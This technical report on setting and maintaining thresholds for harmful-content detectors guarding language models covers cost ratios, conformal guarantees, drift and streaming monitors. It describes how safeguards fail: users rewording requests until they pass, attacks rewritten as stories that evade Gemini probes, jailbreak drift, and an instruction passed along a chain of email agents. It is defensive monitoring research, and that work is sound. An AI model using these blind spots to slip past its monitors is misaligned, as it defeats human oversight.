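These results all come from detectors that scored single requests in English. A detector that scores outputs has other evidence. The answer to an indirect request may contain plainly harmful instructions, which could be easy to detect, or it may be as veiled as the request, like the acid recipe in the riddle. Karne graded Gemma's answers for harm but did not run the detectors on them. The answers are available on request, so another team could run that test without repeating the rest of the study.

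## How is the alarm threshold chosen?

Karne set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless messages. This makes detectors easy to compare, but 1% may be the wrong rate for a deployed system. Developers can calculate the best threshold if they can roughly estimate the harm from a false alarm and from a missed unsafe output. Otherwise, they can choose a false positive rate directly and use statistical methods that guarantee, under certain assumptions, that the true rate doesn't exceed it.

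### Minimising the expected cost

Let M be the cost of a missed detection and A the cost of a false alarm, in any common unit. As before, b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Both s and f depend on the threshold τ, so the average cost per exchange is

C(τ) = b(1 − s(τ))M + (1 − b)f(τ)A.

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold slightly, which raises the false positive rate by Δf and sensitivity by Δs. The extra false alarms cost (1 − b)AΔf, and the extra detections save bMΔs. The change is worth making as long as

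Δs / Δf > (1 − b)A / (bM).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. The curve is usually steep at high thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls, so the cost is lowest where the slope has dropped to (1 − b)A / (bM). Provost and Fawcett use this rule in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* to compare classifiers when nobody knows the costs exactly.

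If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 1,000), or about 10. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point is then justified only if it raises sensitivity by at least ten points. In a million exchanges, the extra point adds 9,999 false alarms, while ten points of sensitivity catch ten more harmful exchanges, and missing each of those would be as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

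The same reasoning works for a single exchange. If the probability that it is harmful is p, an alarm is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)A. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 1,000A), the system should flag any exchange with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A developer who weighs the two errors this way should expect the great majority of alarms to be false and accept that.

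At a threshold of 0.8, the hypothetical detector from the start of this report caught 60% of harmful outputs and had a 1% false positive rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised these figures to 95% and 20%. The table gives the weighted total of its errors over a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, with each false alarm counted as one unit.

| Cost of a miss | Never raise an alarm | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.4 |
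|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 13,999 | 200,480 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 49,999 | 204,980 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 409,999 | 249,980 |

If each miss costs 1,000, the higher threshold is best. Lowering it to 0.4 would raise sensitivity by 35 points and false positives by 19, a slope of only 1.8 points of sensitivity per point of false positives.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers, so one score may need several thresholds. If wrongly closing an account does 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one request, and a miss does the same harm in both cases, the required slope is 1,000 for closing an account and 10 for refusing a request. The threshold for just logging an exchange can be very low.

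### When the costs are uncertain

The developer may not need to know exactly how much worse it is to miss a dangerous answer than to raise a false alarm. Nobody can say with much confidence whether it is 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as bad. In the invented example, the threshold of 0.8 is the best of the options if a miss is between about 170 and 5,400 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the detector isn't worth using, and above it the lower threshold is better.

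Provost and Fawcett recommend this kind of check. In one of their examples, there are five negative cases for every positive one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The required slope is then between 1/5 and 1/2. If the same classifier is best for every slope in that range, only its threshold needs fine-tuning. If several classifiers are each best for part of the range, the developer needs better estimates of the costs.

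The table also shows how bad a wrong guess could be. Picking 0.8 makes the cost 40% higher than necessary if a miss costs 100, and 64% higher if a miss costs 10,000. Picking 0.4 when a miss costs 100 leads to about 20 times the cost of having no detector. The middle choice is fairly safe here, though a real detector has many possible thresholds, and the best one would move more gradually as the cost of a miss changes.

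The cost ratio makes a large difference in some real applications. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of models that screen for autism, calculated the threshold that minimized total cost at several ratios. When a missed case counted as much as an unnecessary referral, the best threshold was 0.48 and the model caught 50% of cases. When a missed case counted twice as much, the threshold fell to 0.34 and sensitivity rose to 73%. At five times as much, the threshold was 0.14 and sensitivity was 99.8%. Higher ratios changed sensitivity very little because the model already caught nearly every case.

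For chatbots, the base rate is uncertain too. When harm is rare, the slope is roughly A / (bM), so overestimating the base rate tenfold has the same effect as overestimating the loss from a miss tenfold.

### Rules that hide a cost ratio

Some developers avoid the question by using a standard formula. Youden's index, which is popular in medicine, is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximising the index implies a relative cost for the two errors that depends on the base rate, even though the formula appears to weight them equally and ignore the base rate. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, and this minimises expected cost only if M/A = (1 − b)/b, where M is the cost of a miss, A is the cost of a false alarm and b is the base rate. A miss therefore counts as much as three false alarms when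 a quarter of patients are ill, and as much as 9,999 when the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

For the invented detector, the index is 0.59 at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.75 at 0.4, so a developer who maximised it would choose 0.4. If a miss actually cost 1,000, a threshold of 0.4 would cost four times as much as one of 0.8.

Smits objects to using the index by default, but not to using it where its implied weighting of errors is reasonable, such as in screening for a rare disease when a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor. The first stage of a cascade is a similar case.

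A developer can make the weights explicit instead. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers chose thresholds for detectors of cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted sum of the false positive rate and the share of attack requests missed on validation data. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic unrelated to hacking. The weight on false positives divided by the weight on misses gives the required slope of the ROC curve, so the weights already account for the harm from each type of error and the base rate. The researchers also tested the detectors on different kinds of data from those used to set the thresholds.

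### Fixing the false positive rate

Calculating expected cost requires estimating sensitivity at each threshold, but there are no examples of unforeseen harms to estimate it from. A broad detector therefore usually needs a rule for choosing the threshold that uses only harmless text.

Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the developer sets a maximum false positive rate α and accepts whatever sensitivity results. The developer picks the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate within α, because a higher one could only lose detections. To find it, the developer scores a calibration set of harmless examples and sorts the scores, a method called quantile calibration. With 10,000 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th lowest score, which leaves 100 examples above it. Feng and colleagues set limits of this kind at 1%, and Cunningham and colleagues set one at 0.1% on WildChat.

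The threshold can be based on how many alarms staff can review, instead of a judgement about the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Provost and Fawcett discuss a workforce that can handle only a fixed number of cases. If one reviewer can read 1,200 alarms a week and the chatbot has a million exchanges a week, the threshold should flag about 0.12% of exchanges.

The limit still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if the developer never states one. If the ROC curve has a slope of 50 at the chosen threshold and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is optimal only if a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Where some harmful examples are available, it's worth calculating this ratio to see whether it looks reasonable.

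Quantile calibration also tends to miss its target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 examples split roughly evenly between the two classes. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with a measured false positive rate of at most 5%. The true rate, which they could calculate because the data were simulated, was at most 5% for only about half of the datasets. Five-fold cross-validation did no better.

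The true false positive rate can differ from the chosen limit because the calibration set is a random sample. Its highest scores may be a little higher or lower than usual, and the threshold moves with them. The problem gets worse at low rates, where only a few examples determine the threshold. With 10,000 harmless examples and a limit of 0.05%, five examples score above the threshold, and the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.1%.

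### A guarantee on average

*Conformal risk control* corrects for this by making the threshold slightly stricter. Suppose that a threshold produces k false alarms on n harmless calibration examples. The developer may use it only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next harmless text as a false alarm. The proof for a detector assumes that, when this text is pooled with the n calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. If the threshold is the calibration score with exactly k others above it, the new text raises an alarm only if it ranks among the top k + 1. This has probability (k + 1) / (n + 1), ignoring ties.

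Certifying a false positive rate of 0.05% with no false alarms on a calibration set of n examples requires 1 / (n + 1) to be at most 0.0005, so the set must contain at least 1,999 examples.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version in *Conformal Risk Control*, covering any bounded loss that can't increase as the threshold moves in a chosen direction. The largest possible loss replaces the 1 in the numerator. False alarms meet this condition because raising the threshold can't add any. The combined loss from false alarms and misses doesn't meet it, because that loss can fall and then rise as the threshold moves. They show that the guarantee can fail badly for losses of that kind. A developer can therefore use the method to limit false alarms or misses, but not to certify that a threshold minimises their combined loss.

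The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so any one developer's false positive rate may still be higher than the guaranteed average. If the threshold equals the highest of 1,999 harmless scores, the true false positive rate averages 0.05%, but there is a 37% chance that it exceeds 0.05% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 0.1%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' own experiments show the same variation. In one, they set a model that outlines gut polyps in medical images to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit even though the average did not.

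### A guarantee for one developer

A company that calibrates its detector once may want a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that keeps the true error rate within the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ. For each threshold, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound, which the true rate is unlikely to exceed. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold for which the bound is within the limit at that threshold and at every higher one.

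For errors that either happen or don't, Bates and colleagues recommend an exact bound from the binomial distribution. If the true false positive rate were α, the chance of no false alarms on n harmless examples would be (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

When α is 0.05%, the developer needs at least 5,990 harmless examples, about three times as many as the guarantee on average requires. Tong and colleagues derive the same minimum from the order of the scores.

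Other bounds can need far more data. With a simple version of Hoeffding's inequality, certifying a false alarm rate of at most 0.05% would take about 6 million harmless examples, even if none of them set off a false alarm. Bates and colleagues include this bound for illustration and advise against using it in practice.

These are minimum numbers, and a developer who can get more examples should use them. If no false alarms are allowed, the threshold can't be lower than the score of the most suspicious harmless text, which may be so high that the detector misses most harmful text. A larger calibration set lets the developer ignore a few extreme examples. The table shows how many harmless examples it takes to certify a false alarm rate of 0.05%.

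| False alarms on the calibration set | Conformal risk control | Exact binomial bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,999 | 5,990 |
| 1 | 3,999 | about 9,500 |
| 5 | 11,999 | about 21,000 |
| 10 | 21,999 | about 33,900 |

The examples must also actually be harmless. If a developer takes them from live traffic in which 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, a sample of 5,990 has a 45% chance of containing at least one harmful exchange. If the detector works, that exchange will probably have one of the highest scores, and the developer will set the threshold above it. The false positive rate would stay within the limit, but the detector would miss every harmful exchange that scored lower than that one. The developer could prevent this with little effort by reading the highest-scoring examples before setting the threshold.

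Both methods require the calibration examples to be representative of the texts the detector will score. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that the guarantee on average assumes the calibration examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The detector must also stay fixed. Bates and colleagues point out that its training data can come from anywhere, so even a badly trained detector can have a valid guarantee, though it would catch very little. If live traffic differs from the calibration set, as it often will, the guarantee no longer applies.

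Developers can limit missed detections in the same way by calibrating on harmful examples. If the threshold catches every calibration example, 19 examples are enough to guarantee 95% sensitivity on average, and 59 are enough to guarantee it with 95% confidence. However, the guarantee covers only harms drawn from the same source as those examples. A broad detector is meant to find harms from other sources, so only its false positive rate can have a useful guarantee.

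### Alarms while the model is writing

When a detector scores each step of an output as the model writes it, a low rate of false alarms per step can still mean a high rate per output. If ten harmless outputs have 20 steps each, and one step in each output scores above the threshold, only 5% of the steps raise an alarm, but all ten outputs are flagged.

The guarantee must therefore cover the whole output, so the threshold is calibrated on the highest score that each harmless output reaches at any step. If at most 1% of harmless outputs ever exceed the threshold, the false positive rate per output is at most 1%, regardless of the number of steps or how closely their scores are related.

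Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared four monitors that work this way. A separate model, the verifier, scores the output so far at each step, and the monitor decides when to raise an alarm. Two of the monitors use a single threshold for every step. One sets it with conformal risk control and the other with a high-probability bound. (Their verifiers give low scores to unsafe text, but the description here keeps higher scores as more suspect.)

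The other two monitors come from *E-valuator* (2025), by Sadhuka and colleagues, which introduced them mainly to detect when an AI agent is failing at a task. They look at the whole history of scores instead of the latest one. At each step t they estimate the ratio

Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far if the output is unsafe) / (probability of the scores so far if it is safe).

The "anytime" version raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms. If the probabilities are exact, a safe output's ratio has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, no matter how long the output is. In practice the probabilities come from classifiers trained on the calibration data, so the guarantee is only approximate. The "PAC" version instead sets the alarm level from the highest ratios that a separate set of safe outputs reached.

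Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitors on mathematical solutions and harmful content. For mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved problems step by step, and a verifier judged each step. All the monitors kept false alarms within their limits except the anytime version, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. On average, the single-threshold monitors raised correct alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than the other two.

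One test of harmful-content detection used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to get a model to misbehave over several turns. Llama Guard, the verifier, scored the conversation up to each turn. Every monitor kept false alarms within its limit, but sensitivity stayed below 0.8, with the PAC version of e-valuator scoring highest. The other test used single exchanges from the FineHarm dataset, with a verifier trained on FineHarm examples in which harmful words were marked individually. Sensitivity was close to 1, and the single-threshold monitors caught the most harmful exchanges. These monitors also raised alarms earlier on both datasets.

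The average delay includes only the unsafe outputs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also caught subtle cases near the end would look slower than one that caught only obvious cases. This could explain part of the difference in delay on the red-teaming conversations. It is less likely to explain the difference on FineHarm, where the single-threshold monitors caught more unsafe outputs and still caught them earlier.

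The quality of the score mattered more than how the threshold was set. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the writing model's own confidence in each word, which needs almost no extra computation. All four monitors got substantially worse, and sensitivity at a limit of about 30% fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5.

The single threshold therefore seems a good default. But the lowest false alarm limit Schirmer and colleagues discuss is 5%, which is 100 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's cascade flagged, and the four monitors might compare differently at 0.05%. The single threshold also ignores that scores may rise or fall as an output gets longer. If harmless answers score higher towards the end, long answers will have most of the false alarms, even when the overall rate is within the limit.

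### One threshold, two kinds of harmful request

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a small example of how much a threshold's effect depends on the test set. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question written by the developer, in this case whether a request was harmful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari, who work at the University of Southern California and not at TypeSafe AI, the publisher of Jev's documentation, tested it on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and on XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests. The table gives the share of requests that Jev flagged at two thresholds.

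| Requests | Average score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful | 0.98 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| XSTest, unsafe | 0.87 | 90.5% | 75.5% |
| XSTest, safe | 0.14 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

A developer who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that raising the threshold to 0.9 removes nearly all the false alarms and costs 1.3 points of sensitivity. On XSTest's unsafe requests, the same change costs 15 points. The slope between the two thresholds is 0.15 with AdvBench and 1.6 with XSTest. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the lower threshold would be the better of the two if a miss cost more than about 68,000 false alarms according to AdvBench, or about 6,100 according to XSTest. (On ordinary traffic, lowering the threshold would probably add fewer false alarms than on XSTest's safe requests, so both figures would be lower.)

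Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a system with three thresholds. It blocks requests with high scores, answers those with low scores, and has Jev check the answers to those in between. When they tuned each system to refuse 4% of safe requests, the three-threshold system answered 3.9% of harmful requests and the single-threshold system answered 4.6%. But they had chosen the thresholds and measured the results on the same requests. A system with more thresholds can be fitted more closely to chance patterns in the test requests, so some of the improvement may not be real.

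They checked this by choosing thresholds on 60% of the requests, allowing at most 10% of the safe ones to be refused, and testing on the rest. The advantage of the extra thresholds disappeared, and both systems refused 14% of the new safe requests. Tong and colleagues found the same overshoot in their simulations, and it's unsurprising here with only 150 safe requests for tuning. The 10% limit allowed 15 refusals among those 150. An exact binomial bound with 95% confidence would have allowed only 8, but that would have required a higher threshold, and the systems would have answered more harmful requests.

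## Does the threshold keep its error rates in use?

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's thresholds overshot even though their tuning and test requests came from the same pool. The pool of requests changes once a threshold is in use. Every calibrated threshold, including one with a conformal guarantee, depends on future traffic resembling the calibration set.

If the detector and its threshold stay fixed, new kinds of harmless text can change only the false positive rate, and new kinds of harmful text can change only sensitivity. A rise in the share of harmful traffic changes neither. People who choose their text in response to the detector are a harder case.

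### New harmless uses

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five detectors of jailbreak prompts on four chat models. They set thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false alarm rates above 5%.

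With a calibration set of only 200, chance could explain a false positive rate of about 9%, but most of the results were higher. MTK also had a lower false positive rate when it was calibrated on the same number of real users' prompts. Some of MTK's safe reference examples came from Dolly, so Dolly prompts scored unusually low and pulled the threshold down, which partly explains the extra false positives. A developer who calibrates on data left over from training can expect the same problem.

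Moving between two collections of real conversations does less damage. Karne's 1% thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second pool.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) showed both error rates going wrong together in a small experiment. Three AI agents passed emails along a chain. One email contained an instruction to add seven to a ticket number and to forward the instruction. Xiao counted an agent's output as harmful if the next two agents then did the sum. The detector, DonkeyRail, scored each output by how much wording it shared with the emails the agent had retrieved. Some of the harmless replies were to users who had asked for a quotation or a reused template.

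Xiao calibrated the threshold on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol, and the threshold flagged none of them. The table gives the results on new harmless replies, which used different request templates and email formats. Sol never passed the instruction on, so there were no harmful outputs from Sol to catch.

| Threshold | Luna, harmful caught | Luna, harmless flagged | Sol, harmless flagged |
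|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 | 98 of 192 |
| Calibrated | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 | 69 of 192 |

The 192 replies produced no false alarms, but they weren't independent because they came from only 24 request templates. If they had been independent, an exact binomial bound would put the true false-alarm rate below about 1.5%. If replies to the same template tend to trigger the detector together, 24 templates without a false alarm rule out only rates above about 12%. In that case, chance could explain Luna's 7.8% but not Sol's 36%.

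This single-author study covers one harmless arithmetic "attack" and 19 harmful outputs, and its detector measures little more than copying. Half of the harmless requests asked for copying, a far higher share than in normal email. The detector also separated Luna's harmful outputs from the new harmless replies poorly (AUROC 0.64), so no threshold would have worked well.

### What broke the Gemini probes

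Google DeepMind tested a better detector on a wider range of shifts. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to score users' prompts, not the model's outputs, for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but chose the thresholds using only short attacks and short ordinary prompts unrelated to coding.

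The researchers then added coding prompts, harmless security questions, longer conversations, known jailbreaks, and prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens to the tests. They made these long prompts by surrounding a short request with whole codebases. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories and checked that the answers were still harmful.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
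|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
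| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe failed on long attacks because it averages over all tokens, so a harmful request of 50 tokens contributes only one part in 18,000 to the average for a 900,000-token prompt. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a harmless prompt of that length then has 900,000 chances to contain a high-scoring token. The version in the table flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, the worst result among several probes of this kind.

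For their main fix, the researchers selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. This compromise reduces the effect of one odd token and keeps the surrounding code from diluting a harmful request. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

Even with the new design, the selected probe missed 42.5% of rewritten attacks and 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such multi-turn conversations. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. Its headline error was only 2.64% because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the error below that of either the probe or Gemini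 alone, though the error bars were wide.

### New harms and people who adapt

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector becomes less accurate, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The popularity of each jailbreak on a public website partly determined how often it appeared in the data, so the timeline is a reconstruction rather than a record of one company's traffic. The data also cover only reusable jailbreaks, and the researchers assumed that the people who wrote them were not trying to avoid this detector.

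A determined user can reword a request until it gets through. They can infer from each refusal that the last version scored too high, even if they never see the score. The harmful text that reaches the model then depends on where the threshold is, so no calibration set collected beforehand can represent it. Lowering the threshold means the user takes longer to find a wording that passes, but it doesn't restore the original sensitivity.

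The rewritten attacks on Gemini show only part of this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, without feedback from the probe. An earlier version that used repeated feedback did not do significantly better, but a patient person with a specific target might. The DeepMind researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The developer can also cause a shift by updating the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that classifiers that read a model's embeddings failed sharply once artificial changes to the embeddings reached about 1% to 2%. The paper recommends retraining the classifiers at every model update. Real updates may change embeddings in other ways, so 2% is not a safe limit. But the experiment shows that a detector can fail even when users send the same text as before.

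### Do stated probabilities stay accurate?

Some detectors report a probability of harm. A developer can use it to set a threshold without a calibration set, but only if the probabilities are accurate. For example, if missing a harmful exchange is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer could flag every exchange with a probability above about 0.1%.

The usual check is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts predictions into groups by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share that were correct, and averages the gaps:

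ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ of the N predictions fall in group m. If a detector is 95% confident about each of 100 texts and right about 70 of them, the gap for that group is 25 points.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine supervised classifiers on 12 benchmarks of prompts and responses. The lowest average ECE was 14.4 points for prompts and 11.4 for responses, and the models were usually overconfident. WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8, but its ECE on them was 34.9 points. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8 points on responses from Qwen and 39.4 on those from Zephyr, so a developer who replaces the chatbot can make the detector's probabilities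 unreliable without changing the detector.

Newer classifiers have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers on unfamiliar benchmarks, but their confidence scores are less reliable than those of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75 points. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether another detector's verdict is right. On unfamiliar datasets, the lowest ECE was 20.6 points, though the models were still good at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones.

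Errors of this size rule out a cut-off at 0.1%. They matter less for quantile calibration, which uses only the order of the scores and would work equally well if every "95%" really meant 70%. But it still needs harmless text to keep producing the same scores. Training might help with that. In *UniGuard* (2026), a training penalty for miscalibrated confidence seemed to keep a threshold meaningful on unfamiliar kinds of input.

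### Counting what nobody flagged

False alarms are fairly easy to measure in live traffic, because the flag rate is close to the false positive rate when harm is much rarer than alarms. In the example with a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a detector with a 1% false positive rate and 95% sensitivity flags 1.009% of exchanges.

The five misses are among the 989,906 exchanges that raised no alarm. A reviewer would have to read about 200,000 of these, chosen at random, to expect to find one miss. At two minutes each, that would take roughly 6,600 hours, or more than three years of work.

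A smaller sample leaves the detector's sensitivity very uncertain. If the reviewer reads 10,000 unflagged exchanges and finds nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the whole group contains at most about 295 misses. If the detector correctly flagged 95 exchanges, its sensitivity could still be as low as 95 / (95 + 295), or 24%.

A language model could read the exchanges faster than people, but it would have the same base-rate problem as the detector. If it wrongly labeled one in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, reading 200,000 exchanges to find one real miss would also produce about 200 false discoveries. People would have to check those too, and the model might fail to flag the real miss if it were disguised.

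### Recalibrating on recent traffic

The simplest remedy for drift is to reset the threshold using recent harmless traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on real users' prompts, it flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of new prompts, close to the 5% target. Its average sensitivity across 12 families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The earlier figures were higher because the old threshold produced far more false alarms than the target allowed.

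The averages hide how much a small change in the threshold can affect detection. On Llama 2, the recalibrated detector caught 11.4% of one family of attacks, which add a suffix to the request. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all of them and raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. Routine recalibration could therefore make the detector catch or miss most of a family of attacks while barely changing the false positive rate.

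Recalibration can't reveal such a change, because it uses only text presumed harmless. It can even cause one if some of that text is harmful. Suppose a developer resets the threshold each week to flag the top 0.1% of unlabelled traffic. If an attack campaign makes up 0.5% of one week's traffic and outscores everything else, the new threshold will catch only a fifth of it. The developer could prevent this by reading the highest-scoring examples before resetting the threshold.

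Retraining the detector works better than moving its threshold. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week on new prompts, using the detector's outputs as labels. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this cut misses from 4% to 0.3%, about as well as retraining with human labels. It worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. The detector would label a completely new attack as harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

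Adding examples of a new attack can also weaken detection of other attacks, so a developer who does this needs to test the others again. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with examples of the suffix attack. On Llama 3, sensitivity to that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average sensitivity to the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced sensitivity to the suffix attack and lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

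### Watching the flag rate

A sudden rise in the flag rate is good evidence that harmless traffic has changed or that an attack is under way, and monitoring it takes no extra effort. If the false positive rate in the example doubled, the detector would raise about 10,000 extra alarms. If sensitivity fell from 95% to zero, it would raise only 95 fewer, which nobody would notice because the number of false alarms varies by about 100 from chance alone.

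Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to make this kind of monitoring sensitive to misses. They trained a probe on the activations of Llama Guard 3 as it scored prompts together with responses. The probe estimates how likely each "safe" verdict is to be wrong, and the monitor raises an alarm if high estimates become more common. They then added ten unfamiliar categories of harm to recorded traffic, one at a time, and increased the share of added items steadily from zero to 30%.

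The monitor detected every category in every run, but the median share at the first alarm was 11.5%, more than 1,000 times the base rate of 0.01%. This method could therefore reveal a large campaign but not a handful of dangerous exchanges. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs where nothing had changed. A standard test comparing the distribution of the classifier's scores over time did about as well, with a median share of 13.4% and no alarms in the unchanged runs.

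Slow detection also occurs outside harmful text. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied a change in which inputs look the same but the right decisions about them differ. For a change affecting 2.5%, monitoring had a detection rate of only 11.3% within 2,000 checks. Input statistics can't help detect such a change, so fresh labels are needed to show what has gone wrong.

### Planting test items

A developer can measure sensitivity by sending known harmful items through the live system. If the detector catches 475 of 500, its sensitivity to items of that kind is probably between 93% and 97%. The developer doesn't have to search real traffic for harmful items, and the test quickly shows when a detector has stopped working after a model update or a recalibration. If the detector screens outputs, the test items must include harmful outputs, since the model may refuse a harmful request.

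The result applies only to the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant. If Piet and colleagues had planted only jailbreaks from their first month, the test would probably have kept showing a miss rate near 0.2% while the real rate rose to 5.5%. New items from people trying to beat the detector would give earlier warning of such a rise, but they wouldn't represent attackers whose methods nobody knows. A developer also has to keep the planted items out of the training data, or the detector may learn to recognise them.

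### Reading just below the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose three of the five misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges. A reviewer who reads a random 2,000 of those expects to find 0.6 misses, compared with 0.01 if the 2,000 were drawn from all the unflagged exchanges. On Llama 2, this method would have exposed the suffix attacks quickly, because they scored just below the recalibrated threshold.

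To estimate the total number of misses, the reviewer must also sample the other 979,906 exchanges and weight each miss by one divided by its chance of selection. If the reviewer reads 2,000 from each group, a miss near the threshold counts as five and a miss from the rest counts as 490. More than 99% of the time, the reviewer will find neither of the two low-scoring misses, so the estimate will omit them. If the reviewer does find one, the estimate will be far too high. The method is therefore a poor way to measure sensitivity, though it is good for finding misses near the threshold.

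Many misses may not be near the threshold. Sandoval and Topcu found that classifiers often label unsafe items "safe" with high confidence. Their probe on the classifier's activations caught 9 to 49 percentage points more of these items than a probe that used only the classifier's confidence score. It therefore makes sense to use a different kind of detector to choose some exchanges for review.

One candidate is the *active monitoring* that Piet and colleagues built alongside their retrained detector. It separates the jailbreak wording in a prompt from the request, attaches that wording to other questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it found some machine-generated attacks unlike anything in the training data, because it tests how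 the wording affects the model. It works only on reusable wording, so it would probably miss the acid recipe, where the riddle and the request are the same text.
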